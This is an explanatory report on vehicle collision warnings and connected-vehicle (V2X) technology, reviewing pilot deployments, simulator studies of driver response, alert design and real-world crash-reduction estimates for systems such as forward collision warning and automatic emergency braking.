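A plain warning alerts the driver to a problem without advising a response. The table compares the more specific advice given by production cars with ideas that exist mainly in research.

| Advice | In production cars | Mainly in research |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | FCW, with a sound and often a symbol or the word "brake" | Commands written for the particular hazard |
| Steer | Steering support on some models, once the driver begins to swerve | An instruction to steer left or right |
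| Slow down | Speed-limit warnings | Advice based on a predicted conflict |
| Do not change lane | Blind spot warning | Warnings based on the predicted paths of several vehicles |
| Take over | Requests to hold the wheel or resume driving | Messages adapted to the driver's attention |

Advice to take another route is a separate category because it needs information from beyond the car's own sensors.

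The EU has required intelligent speed assistance, which helps drivers keep to the speed limit, in new vehicle types since 2022, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026). It is the most widespread form of advice to slow down, but it responds to the speed limit rather than to other road users. EU rules that took effect in July 2024 also require drowsiness and attention warnings, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham clarifies new EU vehicle safety regulation*.

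Steering advice is riskier because the space beside the car may be occupied. Euro NCAP gives credit for steering support that moves the car partly into the next lane only if the system can check that the lane is free. Credit applies from 60 km/h for stationary cars and from 50 km/h for pedestrians and cyclists travelling ahead. These limits fit the calculation above, in which swerving takes less distance than braking at speeds over about 51 km/h (32 mph).

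### Does specific advice work better than a plain alert?

The evidence is weak. Jones's experiment supports showing drivers where the hazard is, but its system did not tell them what to do about it. A more physical alert may also help. In an NHTSA study of several alert types, drivers avoided crashes most often with a tug on the seat belt, yet 17 of the 32 trials with a tug still ended in a crash. This is evidence about how to get a driver's attention, not about whether the instruction "brake" works better than a tone.

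Research on language models has the same gap. *Visionary Co-Driver* (Xiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) combined a language model with video processing to find risky people and vehicles at the roadside. The system highlighted them on a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view, and used eye tracking to decide when to alert the driver. In a study of 41 drivers, it improved their perception of risk. The study did not compare spoken instructions with a tone, and drivers who notice a hazard must still act to avoid a crash.

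*Driver Assistant* (2025) comes closer to testing whether better advice helps, comparing messages from a language model with fixed audio alerts such as "Construction zone approaching". But the fixed alerts sounded at preset road conditions, whether or not the driver was distracted, while the language model was meant to persuade drivers to adjust their other activities. Because the two systems differed in more than their wording, the comparison can't isolate the effect of better advice.

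A fair test would give one group of drivers a tone and another group an instruction, for the same hazards at the same moments, and count the collisions. Some of the instructions should be wrong, because a driver who obeys "steer left" without checking could hit a car they would have had time to notice after a plain alert.

Spoken advice also takes time. At 150 words a minute, a five-word sentence lasts two seconds. In this report's opening example, the driver had a second and a half to respond to the alert, so such a sentence would still be playing when the driver needed to press the pedal. Speech is better suited to hazards several seconds away, such as roadworks or a crowded crossing.

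## What do connected vehicles and roadside sensors add?

On-board sensors need a clear line of sight. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car from the side road approach a crossroads at 15 metres per second (34 mph), both the same distance from the point where their paths cross. A building on the corner, six metres from each path, hides the cars from each other until both are 12 metres from that point, 0.8 seconds before they would meet. Stopping takes 14 metres when braking at 8 metres per second squared, so even automatic emergency braking (AEB) that reacted instantly could not stop the ego vehicle before the crossing point.

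A warning to the driver has to come much sooner. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond travels 22.5 metres before braking, so the alert must sound about 37 metres from the crossing point, or 2.4 seconds before the cars would meet. Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio messages, which vehicles exchange with each other, roadside equipment and phones, can provide that time. Their range is typically a few hundred metres, although buildings reduce it.

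### How a V2X warning works

Each equipped vehicle broadcasts its position, speed, heading and acceleration, typically ten times a second. The position comes mainly from satellite navigation. A computer in the ego vehicle receives the message and projects both vehicles' paths. If the paths cross, it estimates when each vehicle will reach the crossing point, as the time-advantage measure does, and warns the driver if the two times are too close.

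This application is called intersection movement assist. Left-turn assist makes a similar calculation for an oncoming car when the ego vehicle's driver is about to turn across its path. Both still require prediction, because a message can show that a hidden car is travelling at 14 metres per second, but not whether its driver will stop at the junction.

Other messages need less prediction. A car that brakes hard can alert drivers several vehicles back, even when a lorry blocks their view. A traffic light can broadcast when it will change, so a car can warn a driver who is about to run a red light. Hazard messages report dangers such as a broken-down vehicle.

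### Position errors, delays and forged messages

A position error of three metres changes the predicted arrival time of a car travelling at 15 metres per second by only 0.2 seconds, which matters little when two paths clearly cross. But three metres is almost the width of a lane, so the same error can make a car in the next lane appear to be straight ahead.

Delay is easier to correct because the receiver can use the reported speed to estimate how far the car has moved since the message was sent. At 15 metres per second, a car moves 4.5 metres in 0.3 seconds. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared during that time, the corrected position is off by about 0.2 metres. The driver still has 0.3 seconds less to react if the delay holds up the first alert.

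Differences in road height also caused mistaken alerts in a pilot in Tampa, Florida. Lam, Chupp and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Impact Assessment of THEA Connected Vehicle Pilot Safety Applications*, examined 133 intersection alerts and found that 68 concerned a vehicle on an overpass or underpass, whose path crossed the other vehicle's only on a flat map. They also found that 161 of 259 forward collision warnings (FCWs) concerned a vehicle in another lane. Tall buildings distorted satellite positioning in New York, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Piloting Connected Vehicle Technology in New York City's Dense Urban Setting* (2022). Positions may therefore be least accurate on the streets where buildings hide the most traffic.

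A forged message could report a car that does not exist and make drivers brake unnecessarily. Vehicles therefore sign their messages with digital certificates. A valid signature shows only that an approved device sent the message, not that the reported position is correct, and on-board sensors cannot check the position of a car behind a building. Certificates can also fail. *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Phase 3* (Talas, Opie and colleagues, 2021) reports that certificate faults in New York stopped traffic lights from broadcasting their signals until late April 2021.

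### The adoption problem

A warning sent from car to car works only if both cars have radios, whereas a camera works whatever other people drive. If a share p of vehicles has radios and vehicles meet at random, both cars are equipped in p² of encounters. This is 1% of encounters at 10% adoption and 25% at 50% adoption. Adoption has to reach about 71% to cover half of all encounters.

The first buyers therefore get almost no benefit, which is a strong argument for a mandate. An earlier American trial led the Department of Transportation to begin work on a rule requiring radios in all new light vehicles, according to the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center's *Safety Pilot Model Deployment*. Even a mandate would take years to have much effect. If one-fifteenth of the cars on the road were replaced each year, a third would have radios after five years, and both cars would have them in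 only 11% of encounters.

Roadside sensors avoid much of this problem. A camera or radar on a pole can see both roads at a junction, and a transmitter can broadcast the position of every vehicle it detects, including those without radios. Only one of two cars on a collision course then needs a radio for a warning to be possible, and the probability that at least one has a radio is 1 − (1 − p)².

| Share of vehicles with radios | Both cars equipped | At least one car equipped |
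|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 30% | 9% | 51% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 99% |

The last column applies only at junctions with sensors. At 10% adoption, sensors at junctions that account for just over 5% of dangerous encounters would cover as many encounters as car-to-car radio would everywhere. In most of the encounters covered by sensors, only one driver would get the warning, so the benefit per encounter might be smaller. The sensors also have the recognition problems described earlier for cameras and radar in cars, and somebody has to pay for and maintain them.

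### Finding conflicts in long traffic videos

A city has to know where conflicts happen to decide which junctions need sensors. Traffic cameras record these conflicts, but the relevant footage may be only a few seconds among hours of ordinary traffic. *AgenticConflictLens* (Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the recordings for events specified in a written request, such as conflicts between cyclists and turning cars.

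The system first turns the request into a search plan and maps the lanes and crossings in the camera's view. It then quickly scores pairs of road users on six cues, including how close they are, whether they are approaching each other and whether their paths overlap. A slower check applies measures such as time to collision (TTC) to the best candidates and looks for a visible reaction. The system rejects pairs that were merely near each other and records why.

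The team tested the system on 96 hours of video from eight junctions in New York and Bellevue, Washington. Its F1 score for finding conflicts was 0.84 in Bellevue and 0.80 in New York, and it inspected only 8.7% and 11.9% of the video, respectively. A conventional method that analysed every trajectory scored 0.74 and 0.71. It was about as good at identifying which two road users were involved, but took roughly ten minutes to search half an hour of video, while the team's system took about two.

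Every request in the main test matched a real conflict, so the scores don't show what the system does when asked for a conflict that never happened. The definition of a conflict requires a visible response, such as braking or yielding, so it excludes near misses in which nobody reacted. Those may be the near misses most like crashes. The system is useful for reviewing recordings, but it does not issue live warnings.

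### What the American pilots found

The federal government funded three large pilots. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025), the Wyoming pilot equipped about 325 vehicles, including nearly 170 heavy trucks that regularly used Interstate 80, and the New York pilot equipped about 3,000 city fleet vehicles. The Tampa pilot's data for March 2019 to June 2020 include 823 vehicles.

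Tampa's results show the adoption problem. The organisers recruited commuters who used the same expressway so that equipped cars would meet more often than by chance. Even so, Lam and colleagues found that each equipped vehicle was in contact with others for an average of only 86.6 minutes in 16 months, or about 11 seconds a day. Of 8,073 alerts, 508 came from car-to-car applications and the rest from those that used roadside equipment.

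The evaluators checked whether each alert fitted the situation it was designed for. The table covers the alerts that had enough data.

| Alert | Number checked | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead (FCW) | 259 | 85 (33%) |
| Hard braking ahead | 16 | 15 (94%) |
| Crossing vehicle at an intersection | 133 | 28 (21%) |
| Vehicle turning right in front of a tram | 45 | 9 (20%) |
| Pedestrian at a crossing | 9 | 5 (56%) |
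| Too fast on an exit ramp | 1,232 | 628 (51%) |
| Wrong-way driving | 5,614 | At most 359 (6%) |

Of the pilot's alerts, those for pedestrians came closest to warning about road users without radios. Only one of the five valid pedestrian alerts involved a person who was crossing.

Some alerts were silent: the system recorded them without showing them to the driver, allowing a comparison of drivers with and without warnings. After a forward collision warning (FCW), drivers began braking in 1.1 seconds on average if they saw the alert and 1.2 seconds if they did not. On the exit ramp, drivers who saw the alert slowed slightly harder (0.75 against 0.62 metres per second squared). Neither difference was statistically significant.

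Lam and colleagues therefore assumed that these two warnings had no effect on crash risk, which is a stronger conclusion than the data support. They combined the alerts into 12 or 13 groups before comparing them, and only seven groups had braking times for FCW, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. The other applications had too few usable alerts to estimate any effect on crashes.

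Other accounts of Tampa are more favourable. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Before-and-After Study of Connected Vehicle Applications Reveals Mobility Benefits in Travel Time* summarises an evaluation that found lower conflict rates in the expressway authority's pilot. Automotive Fleet describes a later phase, run with carmakers, as a success and reports that it issued more than 22,000 warnings. That figure doesn't show how many crashes were avoided, especially since most of the alerts checked in the earlier phase were invalid.

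New York had more vehicles but few dangerous encounters. Talas and colleagues recorded 2,666 intersection alerts over eight months of 2021, of which only 29 had a TTC below five seconds. Among those 29, warnings were associated with an increase of almost three seconds in the 15th percentile of TTC, the value below which the most dangerous 15% of events fall. The result is statistically significant but fragile, because the comparison divides the 29 events into four groups (vehicles with and without warnings, before and after the warnings were switched on). With only about seven events per group, the 15th percentile depends almost entirely on the lowest one or two.

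The evidence for red-light warnings is somewhat better. Across 2,073 of these events, drivers who got a warning committed about 152 fewer likely violations per 1,000. However, the team counted any car that did not stop completely as a likely violation, even if it slowed down and the light then turned green. The team also had only one month of data from before the warnings were switched on.

Neither city's evaluation showed that V2X prevented crashes. In New York, rear-end crashes that caused only property damage fell by 9.4% after adjustment for traffic volume, but this figure covers all vehicles in the city. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from linking crash records to the equipped vehicles, and the pandemic and other safety projects affected the same period. Talas and colleagues expected the pilot itself to contribute only marginally.

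Drivers had mixed opinions. In surveys summarised in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *NYC Connected Vehicle Pilot Found That 83 Percent of Participants Felt Safer* (2022), 38% said that the alerts helped them drive more safely, while about 46% were concerned about getting too many. (The 83% in the title refers to a phone app that helped 24 people with vision disabilities cross the road.)

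The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Risk Analysis Using Crash and Near-Crash Data Finds a 26 Percent Reduction* gives a larger estimate, comparing the likelihood of a severe-injury crash in a connected vehicle and in one that relies on line of sight. The estimate is inferred from recorded driving, so it indicates what V2X might achieve, not an observed benefit.

### Deployment in the United States, Europe and China

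The United States no longer plans to use the Wi-Fi-based radio from its pilots. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission reassigned more than half of the radio band reserved for vehicle safety, and the country chose C-V2X, a technology derived from mobile phones, for the rest. NHTSA withdrew the proposed mandate in 2023. A 2024 federal plan sets a goal of covering the whole National Highway System by 2036 but does not require carmakers to install radios.

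In Europe, Volkswagen has fitted Wi-Fi-based radios to the Golf as standard since 2019, but other carmakers have preferred the cellular technology. The two kinds of radio cannot communicate directly, which makes the adoption problem worse. If half of all cars had radios, split evenly between the two kinds, the cars could communicate directly in only 12.5% of two-car encounters instead of 25%.

China has backed C-V2X and roadside equipment together. In 2024 its government selected 20 cities and city groups for pilots that connect vehicles, roadside sensors and cloud computing. This approach depends less on how many cars have radios, as the table above shows.

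Hazard messages are easier to introduce because they can travel over ordinary mobile networks. Mazda's North American business has partnered with AAA and the alert company HAAS Alert to send drivers real-time notifications about disabled vehicles, according to Walford (2026) in *Connected Car News*. A two-second delay matters little when the warning is about a broken-down car a kilometre ahead, though it would be serious at a blind junction.

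### Advice to take another route

Connected vehicles can also avoid the site of a crash. Kinchen, Bai and Malikopoulos (2026), in *A Collision-Aware Predictive Rerouting Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, simulated this on three small street networks. Their controller checks the next few road segments on each connected vehicle's route, up to three minutes ahead, for a blockage. It rejects alternative routes that pass through the crash site and compares the others by length, emissions and the congestion predicted by a learned graph network.

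With the new controller, the average trip took 231.8 seconds, compared with 231.9 seconds without rerouting and 230.5 seconds with a simpler method that compared a few short routes using current traffic. The new controller changed routes about half as often as the simpler method (14 times per 1,000 trips instead of 30), which Kinchen and colleagues present as its main advantage. But leaving every vehicle on its original route would avoid route changes entirely and add only 0.1 seconds to the average trip.

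The new controller performed 0.5% to 1.1% better than the average of four rival methods at every level of adoption. This is hard to reconcile with the overall averages, where it performed about 0.5% worse.

The simulation did not show a safety gain. Vehicles under the new controller were exposed to incidents for an average of 9.6 seconds, compared with 7.0 seconds under the simpler method. This comparison is doubtful because the same measure recorded zero exposure for vehicles that were never rerouted. The learned forecasts had a higher average error at 5, 10 and 30 seconds ahead than assuming that congestion would stay the same.

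The controller also had exact information about when and where each simulated crash would block the road. On a real road, it would have to wait for someone to report the crash.

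## How do drivers respond to warnings?

A forward collision warning (FCW) prevents a crash only if, within a second or two, the driver notices the alert, looks at the road, judges what is happening, moves a foot to the brake pedal and presses hard enough. Most measurements of these steps come from driving simulators, where researchers can safely stage the same emergency for every participant.

### The stages of a response

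In *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions* (2002), Lee, McGehee and colleagues put 120 drivers aged 25 to 55 in a simulator at the University of Iowa and told them they were there to judge how realistic it was. Occasionally, a recorded voice asked the driver to press a button near the mirror and count how often the digit four appeared in a rapid series of numbers. Twice, the button press also made the car ahead brake hard, so the danger began just as the driver looked away. Other traffic made it difficult to swerve.

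A third of the drivers had no warning system. The others got a tone and an icon, either early (on average 0.15 seconds after the car ahead began to brake) or late (1.34 seconds after).

| Measure | No warning | Late warning | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes until driver releases accelerator | 2.21 s | 2.10 s | 1.35 s |
| First press of the brake until hardest braking | 1.42 s | 1.74 s | 1.91 s |
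| Average impact speed (zero if no collision) | 4.7 m/s | 1.7 m/s | 0.9 m/s |
| Events that ended in a collision | 45.5% | 22.5% | 8.8% |

The first row combines noticing, looking up and judging, which the experiment did not time separately. Moving the foot from the accelerator to the brake took another 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, with or without a warning. Drivers released the accelerator 1.14 seconds after an early warning and 0.76 seconds after a late one. Adding about 0.4 seconds for the foot movement gives a total of roughly 1.2 to 1.6 seconds from alert to brake pedal. This range includes the 1.5 seconds in the opening example and the 1.2 seconds of Euro NCAP's braking robot.

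Drivers who had an early warning pressed the brake pedal more gradually because they had started sooner and had more room. The warnings did not make drivers brake harder, and Lee and colleagues conclude that a warning's only effect is to bring the driver's attention back to the road.

Drivers also take time to reach their hardest braking after first pressing the pedal. Even the most hurried group needed 0.83 seconds. If the braking force builds up steadily, that adds about eight metres to the 25-metre stop in the opening example. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can reduce this extra distance by strengthening the driver's braking.

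The late warning halved the number of collisions, although drivers released the accelerator only 0.11 seconds earlier on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sorting the events into six patterns helps explain why. In the worst pattern, drivers took an average of three seconds to release the accelerator, and 85% of the events ended in a collision. This pattern accounted for 24 of 77 events without a warning, but only seven of 80 with the late warning and three of 79 with the early one. The late warning apparently worked mainly by preventing these slow reactions. An experiment that reports only average reaction times can therefore miss much of a warning's benefit.

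### Why a warning mainly helps a driver who is looking away

A driver who is watching the road can already see the brake lights ahead. The Volpe Center described a set of 14 collisions with a vehicle ahead, 13 of which involved inattention to the road in front.

Lee and colleagues tested this by repeating part of their experiment with 20 drivers who had no counting task. The early warning cut their collision rate from 14.2% to 0.7%, compared with a drop from 37.9% to 2.1% for distracted drivers in the same situations. (These are estimates from a statistical model. Each group had only about 20 events, so a single crash would be 5%.)

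The warning cut collision rates by about 95% among both distracted and attentive drivers. Lee and colleagues conclude that the two groups benefited equally, but this is true only in relative terms. For every 100 such emergencies in each group, the warning would prevent about 36 collisions among distracted drivers and 13 or 14 among attentive ones. Attentive drivers also get most of the needless alarms, because drivers are attentive most of the time.

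Earlier work cited by Navarro, Reynaud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers’ Visual and Driving Behaviors*, found that warnings sped up drowsy drivers' responses only when the drivers were looking away from the road.

### Simulators and real roads

Drivers respond more slowly to events they don't expect. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis*, list response times from earlier research: 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but ordinary one, and 1.5 seconds for a sudden one. An experiment that repeats an emergency can therefore make drivers seem quicker than they would be on the road. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, 38.3% of first emergencies ended in a collision, compared with 12.5% of second ones.

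Repeating an emergency in an experiment can also distort the apparent effect of the warning. *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking* (Aust, Engström and Viström, 2013) found that the warning had no effect the first time drivers met the emergency, but a strong effect when it recurred. Lee and colleagues found the opposite in the part of their work that included undistracted drivers. In the first emergency, 46% of drivers without a warning crashed, compared with 3% of those with one, and by the second there was little room for the warning to help. This is possibly because their drivers had already completed a practice drive in which the car ahead braked, so the alert was probably not new to them. If so, a driver who has never heard the alert may benefit much less from it than these figures suggest.

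The gains in response time are much smaller on real roads than in simulators. In a simulator study listed by Jeong and colleagues, FCW reduced the average braking time from 1.60 to 1.23 seconds. *Impacts of Collision Warning System on Car following Behavior* analysed 1,613 car-following events from 60,689 km of ordinary driving and found that FCW shortened reaction times by 0.13 seconds in daylight. The Tampa pilot found a statistically insignificant difference of about 0.1 seconds.

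These results are compatible because simulator experiments usually stage the emergency while the driver is looking away, but on the road most drivers are already watching when the car ahead slows. If a warning saved 0.86 seconds (the gain from Lee and colleagues' early warning) in 15% of events and nothing in the others, the average gain would be 0.13 seconds. A small average gain on the road could therefore reflect a large benefit for a few drivers, although it doesn't prove this.

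In road studies, researchers cannot stage emergencies in traffic and often have no comparison without warnings. Jeong and colleagues recorded nearly 16 hours of driving in Seoul with a system that displays people and cyclists close to the vehicle. The driver braked in only about one in 20 encounters. In those, braking came on average about one second after the system first detected someone, whether the display was red (within three metres) or yellow (three to five metres). The study had only one driver and no comparison with the system off.

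In *Safety effectiveness of forward collision warning systems in the vehicle fleet*, Olufowobi, Ivan and colleagues (2025) had 133 people, half with FCW and half without, drive a simulator course with unexpected events. They counted serious conflicts using Hydén's technique, and drivers with FCW had fewer in every scenario. The benefit was most notable in urban areas and in events with pedestrians.

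The team then calculated crash modification factors for fleets in which 10% to 50% of vehicles have FCW. Engineers multiply a road's expected crashes by this factor to estimate the effect of a change, so a factor of 0.9 means 10% fewer crashes. For example, if warnings prevented a hypothetical 40% of an equipped car's conflicts, the simplest calculation would give a factor of 0.96 with 10% of cars equipped and 0.80 with 50%. Crashes may not fall in proportion to conflicts, so these factors are better for comparing scenarios than for forecasting crashes.

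### Sound, vibration and visual alerts

A dashboard light is of little use to a driver who is looking at a phone, but a sound or vibration works wherever the driver is looking. In research reviewed by Lee and colleagues on imminent collision warnings, drivers responded to more real alerts and fewer false ones with sound alone than with a visual display or the two combined. Visual displays were better than sounds at helping drivers keep a safe following distance, which is a continuous task.

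Tactile warnings may work better than visual or auditory ones. *Driving-Simulator-Based Test on the Effectiveness of Auditory Red-Light Running Vehicle Warning System* cites a comparison by Scott and Gray in which tactile warnings improved drivers' braking responses the most.

The seat-belt tug described earlier was also tactile. In that test-track study, NHTSA had 64 drivers follow a car while doing distracting tasks. The car ahead then suddenly steered out of the lane, revealing a stationary full-size balloon car. The alert came 2.1 seconds before impact. If drivers need 1.2 to 1.6 seconds to reach the brake, they had only 0.5 to 0.9 seconds left for braking, which probably explains why more than half of the trials with a tug still ended in a crash.

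Combining alerts may help too, although the evidence is mixed. *Evaluation of Multimodal and Multi-Staged Alerting Strategies for Forward Collision Warning Systems* compared several types of warning in a simulator with a head-up display and a vibrating seat. Drivers reacted fastest to the combined warning, and it did not significantly increase the demands on their eyes. This conflicts with the older finding that sound alone was best, perhaps because the older displays made drivers look away from the road.

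Drivers do not seem to respond faster to louder warnings. Lee and colleagues tested 40 more drivers with tones 10 decibels quieter and 10 decibels louder than the original and found no systematic effect on collisions or braking. If anything, drivers released the accelerator soonest after the quietest tone. That tone was slightly quieter than the simulated road noise, but its high pitch may have made it easy to hear. Lee and colleagues still advise that a tone must be loud enough to be heard over road noise.

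The loud tone did not startle drivers into braking badly, and drivers showed few signs of startle in the experiments. However, every warning was correct. A sudden alarm on an empty road might affect drivers differently, since they would see no reason for it.

More detail does not always make a warning more useful. In a German simulator study with 60 drivers, summarised by US DOT, some people did not understand a visual warning that showed time to collision (TTC) as a number. They preferred to see a distance or a simpler symbol.

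### Do false alarms make drivers ignore warnings?

Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that drivers would come to distrust warnings, which is plausible because most alarms in daily driving are needless. Lee and colleagues thought they saw an early sign of distrust even in their experiment, where no alarm was false. Drivers responded poorly in 88 events there, and had received a warning in 46 of them.

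That interpretation is doubtful. Of those 46 events, 36 involved the late warning, and most followed a pattern in which drivers released the accelerator after an average of 2.28 seconds. The late warning came at about 1.34 seconds, so a typical driver in this pattern reacted roughly 0.9 seconds after it, which is close to the average for all late warnings. Most of these drivers probably responded to the warning but had too little time.

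Some evidence also suggests that drivers distinguish between alarms instead of ignoring them all. In recordings of 1,429 warnings from 14 Tesla owners' cars, drivers slowed by about 14 mph when a crash was possible, 7 mph when it was unlikely and 4 mph when the alarm had no relevant cause. About nine in ten warnings were in the last two groups. But drivers have to slow down more in dangerous situations with or without an alarm, and many of these drivers had begun to look at the road several seconds before the alarm. The recordings are therefore weak evidence that needless alarms do no harm.

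Winkler and colleagues, whose results Jeong and colleagues list, found that response times in one scenario fell from 2.6 seconds without a warning to 1.3 seconds after repeated warnings. In three other scenarios they fell by 0.3 to 0.9 seconds. Some of this gain must come from familiarity with the scenario. More importantly, drivers in experiments usually learn that an alarm means danger, while in everyday driving they mostly learn that it does not. To find out how drivers respond after that everyday experience, researchers would have to give them months of realistic alarms, most of them needless, and then stage an emergency.

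### Annoyance and switching off

A warning that drivers dislike may still work. In the comparison of combined and staged alerts, staged warnings led to better car-following than single ones, but drivers trusted them less and rated the experience worse. A designer who relied on the ratings would choose the less effective warning, although drivers annoyed by the more effective one can turn the system off.

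Carmakers are looking for less annoying alerts. *Trends in Driver Response to Forward Collision Warning* (2024) describes a simulator study of a softer chime and a chime that fades, with 16 drivers in each group. After 15 minutes on a dark rural road, each driver faced one surprise emergency while reading numbers. Using only one emergency per driver avoids practice effects. However, groups of 16 are too small to detect a modest loss of effectiveness, and 15 minutes is too short to measure annoyance.

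Drivers switch off some types of system much more often than others. In a study published in 2017, IIHS researchers inspected cars at dealership service departments and found lane departure warning or lane keeping switched on in only about half of them, compared with more than nine in ten for front crash prevention. A likely reason is that lane warnings sound far more often, including when a driver crosses a line on purpose without signalling. If half of drivers turn off a warning that would prevent 20% of one type of crash, it will prevent only about 10%, or less if those who turn it off are the ones who need it most. The rates may well be different now, since many newer systems vibrate or steer gently instead of beeping.

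Many drivers like forward collision warning (FCW). In euroFOT, a field test in four European countries, 70% of drivers felt that FCW increased safety, according to US DOT. The test consisted of three months of ordinary driving followed by nine months with the systems. It offered FCW together with adaptive cruise control, so some of the approval may be for the cruise control.

### Do drivers take more risks?

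Drivers who trust a warning system might follow more closely or look away more often, which researchers call behavioural adaptation. Even a small change could cancel the system's benefit. By the stopping-distance rule, a driver who reacts 0.13 seconds sooner is no safer than before if they also follow 0.13 seconds closer, which is a little over three metres at 25 metres per second (56 mph).

Studies have found different effects of forward collision warning (FCW) on following distance. Navarro and colleagues cite one in which drivers with FCW followed more closely and another in which they kept a greater distance. Road data from 1,613 car-following events showed no significant change in headway.

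In Navarro and colleagues' own experiment, the warning seemed to make drivers more cautious. Forty people drove a simulator for about six hours over six weeks, half of them with a warning that sounded whenever TTC fell below 3.5 seconds. Two people in the warning group dropped out. During 30 minutes of following a car whose speed kept changing, drivers with the warning had an average of 2.5 near-collisions, about 65% fewer than the 7.05 among drivers without it. Navarro and colleagues suggest that drivers kept an extra margin to avoid setting off the alarm.

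The reduction is less impressive than it looks because the experiment defined a near-collision as a TTC below 3.5 seconds, the same threshold that triggered the alarm. Drivers who learned to avoid the sound would automatically have fewer near-collisions. The alarm was also perfectly accurate and drivers could not turn it off, neither of which is true of the alarms in most cars.

In near-collisions, drivers with the warning took longer to brake than drivers without it. Navarro and colleagues think this is because processing the alarm takes mental effort. Alternatively, the two groups' near-collisions may not have been comparable, because the warned drivers had already avoided many of the events that the others experienced. The smallest TTC in these events did not differ significantly between the groups overall.

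Risky adaptation seems more likely when a system takes over part of the driving. In June 2026, Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reported that lane departure warning and blind spot monitoring are beneficial. But Jessica Jermakian, who leads vehicle research at IIHS, said the institute's data showed no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Motor1 also reported that some assistance systems may increase distraction. The lack of a benefit doesn't prove harm, but it is a reason not to assume that a feature makes a car safer because it does more of the driving.

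### Novice, older and professional drivers

Half of the participants in Navarro and colleagues' experiment were novices with no driving licence. The warning reduced near-collisions about equally for novices and licensed drivers. In the near-collisions that still occurred, novices pressed the brake harder. Novices without a warning also tended to come closer to the car ahead in these events, but that difference was not statistically significant. The "experienced" drivers were about 23 years old and had held a licence for five years on average, so the comparison provides little evidence about people who have driven for decades.

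Older drivers are largely missing from this evidence. Lee and colleagues accepted nobody over 55, and Navarro and colleagues accepted nobody over 45. Slower reactions or poorer hearing could make an early or tactile warning more valuable to older people, but these experiments cannot test that.

In American tests of heavy vehicles, drivers who received a warning of an imminent collision responded significantly faster than those who did not, with no significant difference between day and night. A loaded truck takes longer to stop than a car, so a late warning leaves its driver less room for error, even if the saving in response time is the same.

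## Do these systems prevent crashes on real roads?

Crash records clearly show that automatic emergency braking (AEB) roughly halves the number of times a car runs into the vehicle ahead. There is less evidence for warnings alone, and their estimated effect in cars is much smaller. Pedestrian AEB and lane systems seem to prevent some crashes, but so few that the result depends heavily on the statistical analysis.

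### Estimating the effect without mileage

Most researchers estimate a system's effect with a method called quasi-induced exposure, because police reports don't include the mileage needed to compare crashes per mile in cars with and without the system. The method replaces mileage with the number of crashes of a type that the system should not affect. For AEB, researchers compare crashes in which the car hit the vehicle ahead with control crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. A car driven twice as far should be hit from behind about twice as often, with or without AEB.

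Suppose cars with AEB have 400 relevant crashes and 1,000 control crashes, while cars without it have 800 and 1,000. The odds ratio is

(400 / 1,000) / (800 / 1,000) = 0.5,

and one minus that ratio is the estimated reduction, 50%.

The largest study of this kind comes from PARTS, the partnership in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) gives these counts:

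| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The odds ratio is 0.42, a reduction of 58%. The published reduction is smaller, at 49%, because the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the odds ratio while holding constant driver age, weather, speed limit, vehicle type, model year and other factors.

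The second row of the table shows why the adjustment was necessary. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to struck vehicles across all traffic is one. Even the cars without AEB had a ratio of 0.76, meaning they hit others 24% less often than others hit them. This is probably partly because these cars were newer than the average vehicle on the road.

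### What can bias the estimate

Control crashes correct for how far people drive but not for how carefully they drive. A cautious driver hits fewer cars but may be hit from behind as often as anyone else. If AEB buyers would have had 10% fewer relevant crashes even without the system, the baseline in the invented example should be 720 crashes instead of 800, and the true reduction is 44%. Age, sex and vehicle model account for only part of this difference in caution.

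Equipped cars may also have better headlights, better tyres or other assistance features. Every car with AEB in the PARTS data also had forward collision warning (FCW), so the 49% is the effect of both together.

The data list the features each car left the factory with, but not whether they were switched on when it crashed. The estimates therefore measure the effect of fitting a system, which is what a regulator needs to know, but they understate the effect for a driver who leaves it on. The difference is probably small for AEB and larger for lane systems, which many drivers turn off.

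Minor crashes often go unreported. If AEB slows a car enough to turn a serious crash into a bump, nobody may call the police, and the method counts the crash as prevented even though AEB only made it less severe.

The most serious objection is that AEB might increase the number of control crashes. A car that brakes suddenly could be hit from behind more often, which would make AEB look better than it is. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, found that cars with FCW and AEB were struck from behind 20% more often than cars without them. If the same were true in the PARTS study, the 49% reduction would shrink to about 39%.

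For PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), nine carmakers each supplied odometer readings for one small SUV model and one pickup model, covering 8.6 million vehicles in all. The readings came from dealer visits or directly from the cars, and the researchers used them to estimate each vehicle's mileage at the end of every year. About 280,000 of the vehicles had been in a crash. Per mile, vehicles with automatic emergency braking (AEB) were struck from behind about as often as vehicles without it, or less often.

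This is good evidence against a large bias of the kind Cicchino's result implied. If AEB reduces these crashes, the 49% figure is slightly too low. But the mileage data do not include the driver's age or sex, so this check cannot rule out that careful drivers are more likely to own cars with AEB.

### Half as many front-to-rear crashes

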